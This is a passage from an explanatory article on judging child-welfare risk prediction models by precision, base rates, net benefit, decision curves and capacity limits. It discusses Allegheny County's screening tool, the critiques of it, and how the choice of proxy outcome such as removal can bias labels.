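Nash described the 3,829 as children "not at risk for a negative outcome", which is also too strong. A flagged child was more than seven times as likely as the average child in the test to suffer a critical incident, although the chance was only about one in 23.

The county's own documents still contain this kind of slip. *Report Addendum No.1* (2026), from the Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services, says the later model's AUC of 0.830 means that it classified 83 percent of test cases correctly. An AUC doesn't measure the share of cases classified correctly or the share of flags that are correct.

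### How base rates go wrong

The formula works only if the base rate comes from the families whom the agency will score. Testing a model on artificially balanced data violates this condition most severely. Developers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of cases with and without the event, so that the training data include enough cases of the rare event. If they also test the county's model on balanced data, its precision appears to be 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 75 percent, but on real referrals it would be 14 percent.

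Training on balanced data also inflates the predicted probabilities. A family with a predicted probability of 50 percent from a balanced model has average odds, which in the county means a 5 percent chance. Developers can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by the real odds of the event, here 1 to 19.

Published results don't always make clear whether they come from balanced data. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested whether risk assessments could predict which families at a Midwestern agency would get their children back. The best model using only assessment scores had an accuracy of 86.4 percent but identified just 16.7 percent of the families who did not get their children back. The paper labels the second result as coming from a balanced dataset. But on a test set split evenly between the two outcomes, a model that missed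 so many of those families could be at most about 58 percent accurate, even if it got every other family right.

The test data must therefore have been unbalanced, and perhaps only the training data were balanced. Both percentages would fit a test on 44 families in which six did not get their children back and the model identified one of those six. If so, the result is too noisy to show much about risk assessments in general.

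Moving a model to a place with a different base rate creates the same mismatch without any artificial data. If developers had built the county's model in a place where 10 percent of referrals led to a removal, they would have measured a precision of 25 percent, nearly twice what the county gets. Nash pointed out that researchers had validated the SDM checklist only for California as a whole, not for Los Angeles. Within one county, the base rate also differs between all calls and the referrals that screeners send for investigation. An agency can recalculate precision with its local base rate, but Fanshawe and Fazel note that likelihood ratios can also change with the base rate, so the agency needs to measure sensitivity and specificity again on its own cases.

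Figures can also differ because they count different things. Suppose a model flags 100 referrals with two children each, and in 20 of these families one child enters foster care. Precision is 20 percent if the agency counts referrals and 10 percent if it counts children. Nash's report on AURA refers to children and the column defending AURA refers to referrals, so the reconstruction above is only approximate.

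Lengthening the follow-up also raises the base rate. NCCPR's *New longitudinal study finds epidemic of fear* (2016) notes, in discussing a California study of how many children are reported to the authorities, that a five-year follow-up will naturally find more reports than a one-year follow-up. In Allegheny, 5.4 percent of General Protective Services referrals were followed by a removal within three months, while about one child in eight in the sample for one version of the tool entered foster care within two years. Part of that gap arises because the two figures cover different groups of cases. With the hypothetical model's sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 15 percent at the lower rate and 30 percent at the higher one.

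### A test with a pass mark

The most direct test of precision in children's services took place in England, where What Works for Children's Social Care, a research center, built models with four local authorities and published the results in September 2020. As CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) explains, the models predicted eight outcomes chosen by practitioners. One was whether a child would enter care, or be placed on a formal child protection plan, within six to twelve months of a contact with the authority. The outcomes' base rates ranged from 2 to 17 percent, and seven of the eight were 7 percent or lower.

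Before the analysis, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision. To calculate it, an analyst lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision at each step, weighted by how much sensitivity the step adds. Random scores get an average precision roughly equal to the base rate. None of the 24 models reached 0.65. According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, the models missed on average four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong.

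In 10,000 cases with a base rate of 5 percent, a model with those averages would flag about 250 cases, of which 100 would be correct and 150 would be false alarms. It would miss 400 of the 500 children at risk. The hypothetical county's model has much lower precision but finds 300 of the 500. A developer can usually raise precision by flagging fewer families, so an evaluation has to report the number of missed cases alongside precision. The researchers worried most about the missed cases, because a social worker might take the lack of a flag as a reason not to pursue a valid concern.

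Rights for Children's *Bad decisions* misreports the false alarms by saying that the best model flagged three out of five children who did not need help. In the example, that would be 5,700 children instead of 150.

Fixing the pass mark in advance was good practice because it kept the researchers from choosing a flattering standard after seeing the results. But a single mark was far harder to meet for rarer outcomes. For 65 percent of its flags to be correct, a model needs a likelihood ratio of about 9 at a base rate of 17 percent, 35 at 5 percent and 91 at 2 percent. A model could therefore fail and still be informative. CYP Now's advice to consider whether predictions are "really any better than guessing" understates the value of flags that are correct four times in ten when most of the base rates are below 7 percent.

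The AUCs are stronger evidence against these models. Only ten of the 24 exceeded 0.65, so most ranked children less well than the average tool in Zhu and colleagues' meta-analysis (AUC 0.686). CYP Now reports that the researchers dismissed even those ten as an "easy win", achieved by recognizing the many children who were not at risk. That criticism fits accuracy better than the AUC, because labeling every child as low risk does not raise a model's AUC.

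The test does not rule out better models elsewhere. The researchers thought that having more cases might improve just over half of their models. Adding the text of social workers' reports improved predictions for some outcomes and worsened them for others. Michael Sanders, a co-author, suspected that such text goes out of date quickly as staff and practices change. He told Community Care that it was now up to anyone who says such models work to publish how effective they are.

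### When many false alarms may be acceptable

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the agency does with flagged cases. Dividing one by the precision gives the number of flagged cases that staff must look at for each correct flag, which is about seven in the hypothetical county and 23 for AURA. Carrying out 22 unnecessary home investigations for each necessary one would be hard to defend, but having a supervisor review 23 files might be worthwhile if the reviews helped to prevent a death. Los Angeles now uses its later model in roughly this way, to give closer supervision to investigations already under way.

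Fanshawe and Fazel similarly argue that, in suicide prevention, learning that a patient's risk is 5 to 10 percent instead of 1 percent can be useful alongside a clinical assessment if the response is cheap and helpful, such as a safety plan. They add that some effective ways of preventing suicide need no individual risk assessment. Some ways of helping families may not need one either, and an agency that can afford to offer a service to everyone has less use for a risk score. An offer of help is a mild response only if parents can refuse it without arousing suspicion.

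Agencies produce many apparent false alarms without a model, too. Besharov (1985), the first director of the U.S. National Center on Child Abuse and Neglect, complained that a "flood of unfounded reports" was endangering abused children. In 2024, agencies confirmed maltreatment for fewer than one in six of the children they looked into. However, Drake, in *Unraveling "Unsubstantiated"*, criticizes using this confirmation, called substantiation, to judge whether a referral was appropriate.

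Checklists also produce many false alarms. Nash cites a California study that followed families for 18 months after they were assessed with the SDM checklist. Among those rated at very high risk, 49.4 percent had another investigation, 22.9 percent had a substantiated allegation and 13.4 percent had a child removed. If removal is the outcome that counts, about 87 percent of the families rated at very high risk were false alarms, almost the same share as in the hypothetical county.

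Similar percentages from different places don't show that a model and a checklist are equally good, because the base rates and follow-up periods differ. The California comparison that Putnam-Hornstein led avoided this problem, and its model's flags were wrong about half as often as the checklist's. The news outlet The Markup obtained an internal audit of the model used by New York City's child welfare agency. The auditors found that the model predicted which past cases had ended in harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria (*The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, 2025). They also thought that the data behind the model probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", which could affect the recorded harms as well as the predictions.

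## Setting the threshold for action

About 86 percent of the flags in the hypothetical county are false alarms. Whether the county flags too many families depends on how much harm a needless investigation does compared with the good a needed one does. With even a rough ratio of the two, the county can work out the lowest probability at which an investigation is worthwhile.

### The threshold rule

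Let *H* be the harm of investigating a family that didn't need it, including the family's fear and the hours that the investigator could have spent on someone else. Let *B* be the benefit of investigating a family that did need it. If a family has a probability *p* of needing an investigation, the expected benefit of investigating is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. Investigating is worthwhile when

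*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*. The county should therefore investigate when *p* is above a threshold *t*:

*t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

*Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction models, derives the same rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so neither needs a dollar value. If a needed investigation does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, *t* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If it does 49 times as much, *t* is 2 percent.

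A threshold of 10 percent means the county is willing to investigate up to ten families to find one that needed it, and a threshold of 2 percent means up to 50.

In the county's figures, removal within two years is the proxy for needing an investigation. This overstates the benefit of investigations, because some will not help a family whose child later enters foster care. If only half of these families benefit, the average benefit falls from 9 to 4.5 times the harm, and *t* rises from 10 to 18 percent.

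The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. If the county's model predicted twice every family's true chance of a removal, a threshold of 10 percent would flag families whose true chance was as low as 5 percent. Under the rule, a 5 percent threshold implies that a needed investigation does 19 times as much good as a needless one does harm, rather than nine times.

### Net benefit

The same reasoning applies to comparing whole screening rules. The county's present rule, rule A, has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. Suppose the county could lower the threshold on the same score to get rule B, with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 68 percent. Rule B would flag 3,390 referrals instead of 2,200. It would catch 350 removals instead of 300, but would also raise 3,040 false alarms instead of 1,900.

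Net benefit puts the two kinds of result on one scale. If TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and *n* the number of cases assessed, then:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last factor, *t*/(1 − *t*), equals *H*/*B*, so it converts false alarms into the same units as correct flags. At a threshold of 10 percent it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct flag. Rule A's net benefit is then 0.03 − 0.19/9 = 0.0089. Using rule A on 10,000 referrals is therefore worth as much as finding 89 of the removals with no false alarms.

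The table gives the net benefit of both rules, and of investigating every referral, at five thresholds. Investigating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold *t* | Most families the county would investigate to find one removal | Rule A | Rule B | Investigate everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0.0261 | 0.0288 | 0.0306 |
| 3% | 33 | 0.0241 | 0.0256 | 0.0206 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.0200 | 0.0190 | 0.0000 |
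| 10% | 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0012 | −0.0556 |
| 15% | 7 | −0.0035 | −0.0186 | −0.1176 |

Both rows use the same model. At 10 percent, rule A is clearly best, and investigating everyone would be far worse than investigating nobody. At 2 percent, the order reverses, and the county would do best to drop the model and investigate every call.

Rule B catches 50 more removals than rule A but adds 1,140 false alarms. Only 4.2 percent of its additional flags are therefore correct, so it is better than rule A only if *t* is below 4.2 percent. If *t* is below 2.3 percent, investigating everyone is better than using rule B. If *t* is above 13.6 percent, which is rule A's precision, investigating nobody is better than using either rule.

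If a county will accept ten investigations for each removal, that limit applies to the least risky families it flags. Rule B averages one removal for every 9.7 investigations, but the 1,190 families that it flags and rule A does not would yield only one for every 24. A county that checks only the average will flag too many families.

### Decision curves

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits the method to Vickers and Elkin's 2006 article in *Medical Decision Making*. They wanted a method that was practical enough for routine statistical work, unlike a full decision analysis, and more informative than the usual measures of ranking and calibration, which don't directly show whether a model is worth using.

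To draw a decision curve, an analyst picks a range of reasonable thresholds and, at each threshold *t*, flags every case whose predicted probability is at or above *t*, calculates the net benefit and plots it. The model's flags therefore change along the curve, whereas rules A and B flag the same cases in every row of the table. Two more lines show the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. The model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve lies above both lines.

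A decision curve reflects errors in both ranking and calibration. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes a comparison of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One model had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. Those two facts don't show whether the better ranking makes up for the worse calibration, but a doctor can tell which model to use by comparing their net benefit at the doctor's own threshold.

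Estimates of net benefit are also noisy. At a threshold of 10 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for rule A's net benefit runs from about 0.005 to 0.012 in the county with 10,000 referrals. In a county with the same rates but only 1,000 referrals, it runs from about −0.002 to 0.020, so that county couldn't rule out that its model was slightly worse than investigating nobody. As with the AUC, siblings and repeat referrals make the real uncertainty larger.

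Child protection seems to have made little or no use of decision curves. Searches turn up no published curve for a child welfare model, though one may exist. *Prediction models for maltreatment risk* (Ahmed and Shaban, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that developed or tested such models. It found moderate to high discrimination, meaning that the models ranked cases fairly well, but "limited calibration and decision-analytic evaluation". Agencies thus have good information about ranking, but little about whether the probabilities are sound or how benefits compare with harms, both of which the threshold rule requires. An agency that has already tested a model can fill this gap with data it already has, because a decision curve requires only the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

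### When people disagree about the costs

Many people will object that nobody can say how many families it is worth frightening to find one child in danger. Parents who have been investigated and pediatricians who have treated battered children would probably give different ratios. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as typically subjective, even in medicine, and as varying from one clinician or patient to another.

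People need to agree on the exact ratio only if it would change the decision. Suppose the county asks supervisors, parents' lawyers and doctors how many families they would investigate to find one removal, and their answers range from eight to 20. The corresponding thresholds run from 12.5 down to 5 percent. Rule A has the highest net benefit throughout that range, so the county can adopt it without settling the disagreement. If some of them would go as high as 40 families, a threshold of 2.5 percent, the disagreement affects the choice of rule. The curve shows that anyone who would investigate more than about 24 families to find one removal should prefer rule B to rule A.

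If the county picks rule B over rule A, it accepts about 23 needless investigations for each additional removal it catches, even if it never calculates or documents that tradeoff. If it finds this number indefensible, it has reason to reconsider its threshold.

A stronger version of the objection is that the harm (*H*) and benefit (*B*) vary between families. For example, an investigation may do more harm to a mother who has fled a violent partner, and preventing a fatal injury matters more than preventing a short stay in foster care. Net benefit uses average values of *H* and *B*. A county can calculate it separately for types of families or outcomes where it thinks these values differ, if it has enough cases of each.

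An agency can also set a different threshold for each response. If a needless file review by a supervisor did a tenth of the harm of a needless investigation, and a useful review did a third of the good of a useful investigation, a 10 percent threshold for investigating would imply a threshold of about 3 percent for reviewing the file. Los Angeles uses one model both to add supervision and to help managers call off investigations, so it needs a separate threshold for each.

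### Limited capacity

So far we have assumed that the county can investigate as many families as it likes. Suppose instead that it has only enough investigators for 3,000 investigations. Rule B produces 3,390 flags, so the county would have to choose 390 to leave uninvestigated.

If screeners see only whether a referral has a flag, and they pass on flagged referrals in order of arrival until the places run out, the county will find about 310 removals. If it instead starts with the 2,200 highest-scoring referrals, which rule A would also flag, and gives the remaining 800 places to others on rule B's list, it will find about 334. The second method finds about 24 more removals with the same number of places because it uses the whole score instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

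The natural measures for an agency with limited capacity are precision and recall among the *k* highest-scoring cases, where *k* is the number of cases staff can handle. Precision at *k* is the share of those cases in which the event occurs. Recall at *k* is the share of all events that those cases include, which equals sensitivity at the threshold set by capacity. With *k* at 3,000, the county's precision is 334/3,000, or 11 percent, and its recall is 334/500, or 67 percent.

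The maximum precision and recall depend on *k*. Only 500 of the county's referrals lead to a removal, so even a perfect model would have a precision of 17 percent among the top 3,000. If the county could investigate only 200 families, a perfect model would have a recall of 40 percent. Reports of top-*k* results should therefore include *k* and the total numbers of cases and events.

*Children in the public benefit system at risk of maltreatment* reports an AUC of 0.76 for a model that used records of New Zealand children born between 2003 and 2006. Of the children in the highest-scoring tenth, 47.8 percent had a substantiated finding of maltreatment by the age of five. That percentage would be more useful than the AUC to an agency that could offer help to one child in ten.

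Capacity sets an upper limit on investigations, but it doesn't make every investigation within the limit worthwhile. If the county's threshold is 10 percent, it should stop after rule A's 2,200 families, since only about 4 percent of the next 800 would later have a child removed. The spare investigators would do more good by giving each existing case more time. If the threshold is 2 percent, the county should use its full capacity of 3,000 investigations and ask for more capacity.

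In practice, referrals arrive one at a time, so a screener can't wait until the end of the year to see which ones scored in the top 3,000. The county has to set a cut-off score in advance, based on past cases, and in a busy month more families will reach it than investigators can visit.

Staff shortages can affect screening even before anyone sees a score. In late 2017, Allegheny County's screening office was short of staff and call volume was rising. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), screeners began sorting calls into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the model. A week or two later, some calls in the last group turned out to have high-risk scores. The county admits that it was lucky to discover the practice, and it now monitors how long each referral waits for a score. Measuring recall at *k* on a test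 dataset would not have revealed the delay.

### More capacity or a better model

An agency with money to spend can hire more staff or try to improve its predictions. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, offers a way to compare the two, called the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity / gain from a small improvement in prediction

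The ratio compares the benefit of a small increase in capacity with the benefit of an equally small improvement in prediction. If it is 3, the agency should expand capacity unless doing so costs more than three times as much as improving prediction. In the simplest case, the benefit of helping varies between people along a bell curve, and the model explains a share γ² of that variation. If the agency can help a share α of the population, the ratio is γ/α. For example, a model that explains 4 percent of the variation has a γ of 0.2. If the agency can help only 5 percent of people, the ratio is 0.2/0.05 = 4, which favors helping more people. This is because when places are very scarce, many people just below the cut-off would benefit almost as much as those above it.

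In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. They measured a predictive model's value by the share of those people it finds at a fixed capacity (recall at *k*). In their mathematical model, better prediction matters most when existing predictions are nearly useless or nearly perfect. Between those extremes, when capacity is no larger than the group in need, a small increase in capacity usually improves recall more than an equally small increase in the share of variation the predictions explain.

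They then tested this on records of 553,980 spells of unemployment in Germany, training a model on early spells and testing it on later ones. The model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed out of work. About 15 percent of spells lasted more than a year. An employment office that screened the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have found 28 percent of these long-term cases. It would have found 56 percent by screening a quarter of jobseekers, and three-quarters by screening about 40 percent.

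A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one sheet of paper, did nearly as well. It lost between 1 and 8 percent of the complex model's value, depending on capacity and on how many people the office was looking for. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues suggest asking how many more people an office would have to screen with the simple model to match the complex one. A child welfare agency could ask a vendor the same question, since a manager can weigh "200 more investigations a year" more easily than a difference of 0.02 in AUC.

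Suppose investigators in the hypothetical county now visit the 2,200 families whom rule A flags. With 800 more investigations, they would find about 34 more removals. The county could instead find the same 34 without more investigations by raising the model's sensitivity among the top 2,200 referrals from 60 to 67 percent. If false alarms did no harm, the county would only need to compare the price of a better model with the price of more investigations. Allegheny spent $1,185,424 on the first version of its tool, including about $405,000 for two outside evaluations. A model also needs maintenance, but more investigators mean a larger payroll every year.

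Both papers leave out the harm that false alarms cause in child protection. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who turns out not to be in need does no damage, which is reasonable for an offer of job training. Perdomo warns that the results apply only to giving out goods and may not hold for invasive medical tests, for example. A child protection investigation is more like an invasive medical test than an offer of job training.

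Including the harm of needless investigations can reverse the answer. Of the county's 800 additional investigations, about 766 would be needless. At a threshold of 10 percent, their harm equals the benefit of 85 correct flags. The expansion finds only 34 removals, so the county is worse off by the equivalent of 51 correct flags. At 2 percent, the harm equals the benefit of only about 16 correct flags, which leaves a net gain of 18. The better model produces a gain at either threshold because it replaces false alarms with correct flags. The case for capacity over prediction is therefore strong for services that parents can freely refuse, such as childcare or help with rent. For investigations, it holds only if *t* is low enough, which is below 4.2 percent in this county.

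### Score bands and household scores in Allegheny

The threshold rule starts from a probability, but Allegheny's screeners see a score instead. The tool converts each child's probability into one of 20 scores, each covering 5 percent of the children's referrals in the developers' test data from 2010 to 2014. For the American Civil Liberties Union's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick and colleagues studied this conversion and other design choices, using data and model weights that the county had given the organization. They argue that such choices are policy decisions, even though developers tend to treat them as technical ones.

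A 2018 paper on the tool by Chouldechova and colleagues, quoted by the ACLU, called the use of 20 equal bands "not a principled decision". Fewer than half of the children who score 20 are removed, although the score looks like near-certainty. The bands also make it hard to see what threshold the county is using. A high-risk cut-off of 18 is a position in a ranking of old cases, so it doesn't show how many families the county is willing to investigate to find one removal. If removals became rarer, the same cut-off would mean a lower chance of removal.

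The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that it had designed its original threshold to capture as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. This aim is reasonable, but alone it would justify investigating everyone, since lowering the threshold captures more of these children. The county must also have considered some limit on needless investigations, but its explanation doesn't include one.

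A second choice was to judge each household by its highest-scoring child. The ACLU gives the example of a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. The county's default is to investigate this family because of the eldest child's score.

Giving a referral the highest score of any child in it pushes scores up. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of children's referrals, but 24 percent of whole referrals met the high-risk protocol under the 2019 rules, according to a report the developers wrote for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The ACLU calculated that the protocol would have labeled 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households high risk.

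Using the maximum is easier to defend than the ACLU implies when it describes the result as treating families as "risky by association". An investigator visits the whole household, so the relevant probability is the chance that at least one child will be removed, which can't be lower than the highest individual chance. For three children who each have an 8 percent chance, the household's chance would be 22 percent if their removals were independent and 8 percent if they would always be removed together. The maximum is thus a cautious estimate of the household's risk. The problem is that it is placed on a scale built for individual children, so the "top 15 percent" is not 15 percent of the families screeners deal with. A county could keep the maximum and build the bands from household scores instead.

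The ACLU asked the county twice to comment on its findings but had received no reply when the analysis came out. Earlier county documents, which the ACLU cites, partly answer the findings: staff had to assess every child on a referral long before the tool existed, and the county's choice of which child to record as the alleged victim was "somewhat arbitrary". That is a good reason not to rely on the alleged victim's score alone, but it doesn't explain why screeners can't see all three scores. The county now says on its website that the tool supports professional judgment and does not replace it. Screeners could use their judgment better if they could see that the score of 18 belonged to a teenager whom the caller hadn't mentioned.

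The choice of unit also affects the published accuracy figures. The developers mostly reported results for individual children, while screeners act on households. The ACLU tested six combinations of ways to assign scores and count removals. The tool often looked best when measured by child. It sometimes had a lower AUC and more false positives when measured in ways closer to its actual use. A county should therefore calculate net benefit by household before setting a threshold, because it decides whether to investigate a household.

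When Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such a record that it labeled high risk fell by more than 10 percent. They also found people in the data who were identical on every input except whether the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioral health services. Those with that history scored up to three points higher, which is enough to move a family from 15 to the high-risk cut-off of 18.

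These findings show that the county had real alternatives, but not how each would have performed. The ACLU tested a version of the model that the county has since replaced, using cases from before the tool came into use. For that reason, a summary by the ACLU of Florida claims only that showing the highest score "could have" led to inequitable outcomes. Two models with almost the same AUC can also perform differently at the cut-off. Before dropping the probation records, a county should compare the net benefit for households of the models with and without them, at the thresholds it is considering. If the net benefit is about equal, the county has no reason based on accuracy to keep an input that many parents would consider unfair.

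## Choosing the outcome to predict and to test against

The calculations so far have counted a removal within two years as the sign that a family needed an investigation. An agency wants to know whether a child is in danger at home, but no database records that. Developers therefore train a model on a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the danger, and usually test whether it predicts the same event in other cases. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on such proxies, points out that people often base decisions on things nobody can observe directly, while models predict the labels in the data. It found that few experiments on how people work with algorithms had examined this difference.

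### Five possible outcomes

The table's figures for re-referral, removal and death come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), in which the developers of Allegheny's model compared several targets. The substantiation figure is national, for 2024, and the injury figures come from the hospital study described below.

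| Outcome | What it captures | Who decides | How common | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-referral | Continuing concern about a family | Whoever calls the hotline | 49% of children within two years | Some families attract more calls than others in the same danger |
| Substantiation | Evidence for a particular allegation | An investigator | 15.8% of children whom agencies looked into | Standards vary, and an unproven allegation may be true |
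| Removal | Danger that officials thought too serious to leave a child at home | Caseworkers and a judge | 9% of children within two years | Practice varies, and many endangered children stay at home |
| Hospital visit for an abuse injury | Physical harm | Whoever brings the child in, and the doctor who names the cause | 0.2% of low-scoring and 2% of high-scoring children | Most neglect leaves no injury, and doctors miss some abuse |
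| Death or near-death from maltreatment | The worst harm | Doctors and official reviewers | About 0.1% | Too rare to train a model on in one county |

The choice of outcome can change which children look riskier. Within two years, 53 percent of the children whom Allegheny had screened out were referred again, compared with 45 percent of those it had screened in. But 5 percent of the screened-out children were removed and placed in foster care, compared with 13 percent of the screened-in children. These differences arise partly because the screening decision itself affects what happens next.

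Substantiation was not a usable outcome in Allegheny because, according to the developers, General Protective Services referrals, which make up most of the county's calls, had no very meaningful definition of substantiated maltreatment. It would have been a doubtful target even with a clear definition. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study of health insurance records, cites research in which unsubstantiated reports strongly predicted later substantiated ones, fatal injuries and emergency visits. A model that treated every unsubstantiated case as safe would learn from many wrong labels.

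Deaths and near-deaths are closest to what agencies most want to prevent, but the developers found only 21 children whom someone had referred more than 50 days before such an event. Screeners had closed ten of the 21 referrals. The developers could calculate a removal score for 18 of the children, and half of those scored 15 or more out of 20. If each score covered a twentieth of all children, about 30 percent would score that high. The model therefore did somewhat better than chance, but 18 cases are too few to be sure.

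### How label bias works

Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the real harm differs systematically between families. Suppose two offices each handle 5,000 of the hypothetical county's referrals, and 500 of the referrals at each office involve a child in serious danger. One office removes 300 of these children and the other removes 200, and neither removes any others. A model whose only input is the office would predict a 6 percent chance of removal at the first and 4 percent at the second. These predictions are perfectly calibrated for removal, with an AUC of about 0.55. But the chance of serious danger is 10 percent at both offices, so the AUC for danger is 0.5, no better than guessing. A test on next year's removals would not reveal the problem if each office's removal rate stayed the same.

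The general relationship is as follows. For a family with records *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the chance that the child is in danger, *a*(*x*) the chance that the authorities remove the child if so, and *b*(*x*) the chance that they remove the child if not. Then:

chance of removal = *d*(*x*) × *a*(*x*) + [1 − *d*(*x*)] × *b*(*x*)

If the authorities remove endangered children at a higher rate than other children, and each rate is the same for every family, then ranking families by their chance of removal also ranks them by danger. This is true even if the authorities miss most of the endangered children. The ranking can be wrong if either rate depends on something in the records, such as the neighborhood or how well the agency already knows the family. More data won't fix this, because a model that predicts removal better will also learn the authorities' habits more precisely.

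Some risk assessments build the agency's view of a family into the score. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) examined a checklist called WARM and found that a parent's cooperation with the agency was a significant predictor of the checklist's measure of maltreatment risk. Caseworkers rate cooperation without input from the parent, and the rating may depend partly on how skillfully the caseworker has dealt with the family. Refusing to let anyone see an injured child is a real warning sign, but a parent who resents the agency after a needless investigation could also be rated uncooperative.

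### Why Allegheny dropped re-referral

The first version of Allegheny's tool had one model for re-referral among families screened out and another for removal among families screened in. Screeners saw only the highest score that any child received from either model. If a child scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and no sibling scored higher, the screener saw 15 and could not tell whether it was for removal or re-referral.

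In 2019, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave several reasons for keeping only the removal model. High re-referral scores could reflect repeated calls about the same issue, as in a custody dispute. Referral was also the most racially disproportionate step, so a model that predicted further referrals tended to overrepresent Black children. Screeners had found that calls with high re-referral scores seemed less suitable for investigation. A comparison with hospital records also suggested that the re-referral scores added nothing to the removal scores.

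The hospital comparison is the strongest of these reasons because it doesn't rely on anyone's impression of which calls are serious. Re-referral does have an advantage, because a neighbor or teacher can report a family again whether or not the county investigated the last call, whereas removal rarely happens without an investigation. The county lost its only direct prediction about the families it screened out when it dropped re-referral.

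### The dispute over removal

The developers argue for predicting removal because it is at the extreme end of what an agency can do. Caseworkers must be worried enough to take a child from home, and later versions of the tool count only court-ordered removals. A single angry caller can cause a re-referral but not a removal. Removal is also common enough for a model to learn from, unlike death.

Critics reply that the tool predicts what the agency will do rather than what will happen to the child. The ACLU of Florida describes the score as the "risk" that the agency will place the child in foster care. The ACLU asks how anyone can detect the tool's errors if its scores influence the removals used to check it. The developers accept much of this criticism, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services called it a valid concern that such models may predict how institutions respond instead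 of the underlying risk.

A court's approval makes a removal harder to dismiss as one caseworker's opinion, but the court sees only the cases that the agency brings, and the agency gathers most of the evidence.

Predicting removal also leaves out children whom an agency could help at home. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, argue that a hotline that gave priority only to likely removals could miss these children, and that families might come to see the agency as an adversary. To look for such cases in hotline data, they trained a model to predict screeners' past decisions, then estimated whether each prediction drew on the decisions of many screeners or only a few. Only one screener had handled each call, but this let them infer where screeners would agree. They found cases that screeners consistently treated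 as high risk but that a model trained on removals did not.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training a model on the screeners' decisions where the screeners appear to agree, and on removals elsewhere. This significantly improved precision for the cases that the removal model had missed. It is an improvement only if the screeners were right, and the researchers acknowledge that screeners can agree because they share a mistake or prejudice. The recorded outcomes can't show whether the screeners were right, because those outcomes are the labels in dispute.

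Whether removal is a good enough proxy depends on how the agency will use the score. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes how Allegheny also uses a model that predicts removal to prioritize families of newborns for preventive services. A mother who is exhausted and short of money may benefit greatly from a home visitor even if nobody would consider removing her baby. Removal is therefore a worse proxy when the agency is choosing whom to help than when it is choosing whom to investigate.

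### Testing the score on hospital records

Testing a model on records that the agency doesn't produce can show whether it predicts more than the agency's behavior. The main study of this kind, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics, 2020), linked 47,305 children referred in Allegheny between April 2010 and May 2016 to the records of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. It compared the 5 percent of children with the highest removal scores with the half who had the lowest. The tool's developers co-wrote the study, but screeners could not have acted on the scores, because the county only began using the tool in August 2016.

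| Children with a hospital visit for | Highest-scoring 5% | Lowest-scoring 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 per 100 | 4.9 per 100 |
| An abuse injury | 2.0 per 100 | 0.2 per 100 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 per 100 | 0.1 per 100 |

As a placebo test, the study also looked at visits for cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause. If high-scoring children went to this hospital more often in general, they should have had more cancer visits too, but the study found no such association.

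These results are hard to explain if removals reflect only agency habit, because the tenfold difference in abuse injuries is large and comes from a different institution's records. The study gives less support to using the score to find injured children, since 98 of every 100 children in the top group had no recorded visit for an abuse injury. The bottom group is also ten times as large. If the groups were exactly 5 and 50 percent of the children, each included roughly 50 children with an abuse injury, so a low score did not mean that a child was safe.

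The developers' earlier Allegheny County Department of Human Services report used the same hospital and broke the injuries down further. Children whose highest score was 20 were 17 times as likely as those who never scored above 1 to have a hospital visit for an assault (3.14 against 0.18 percent). For accidental falls, the ratio was only 1.4. Greater use of the hospital by high-scoring children would raise both ratios, so it can't account for most of the difference in assaults. However, the analysis used each child's highest score from any referral and counted injuries as far back as 2002, so some of the injuries may have led to the referral that produced the score.

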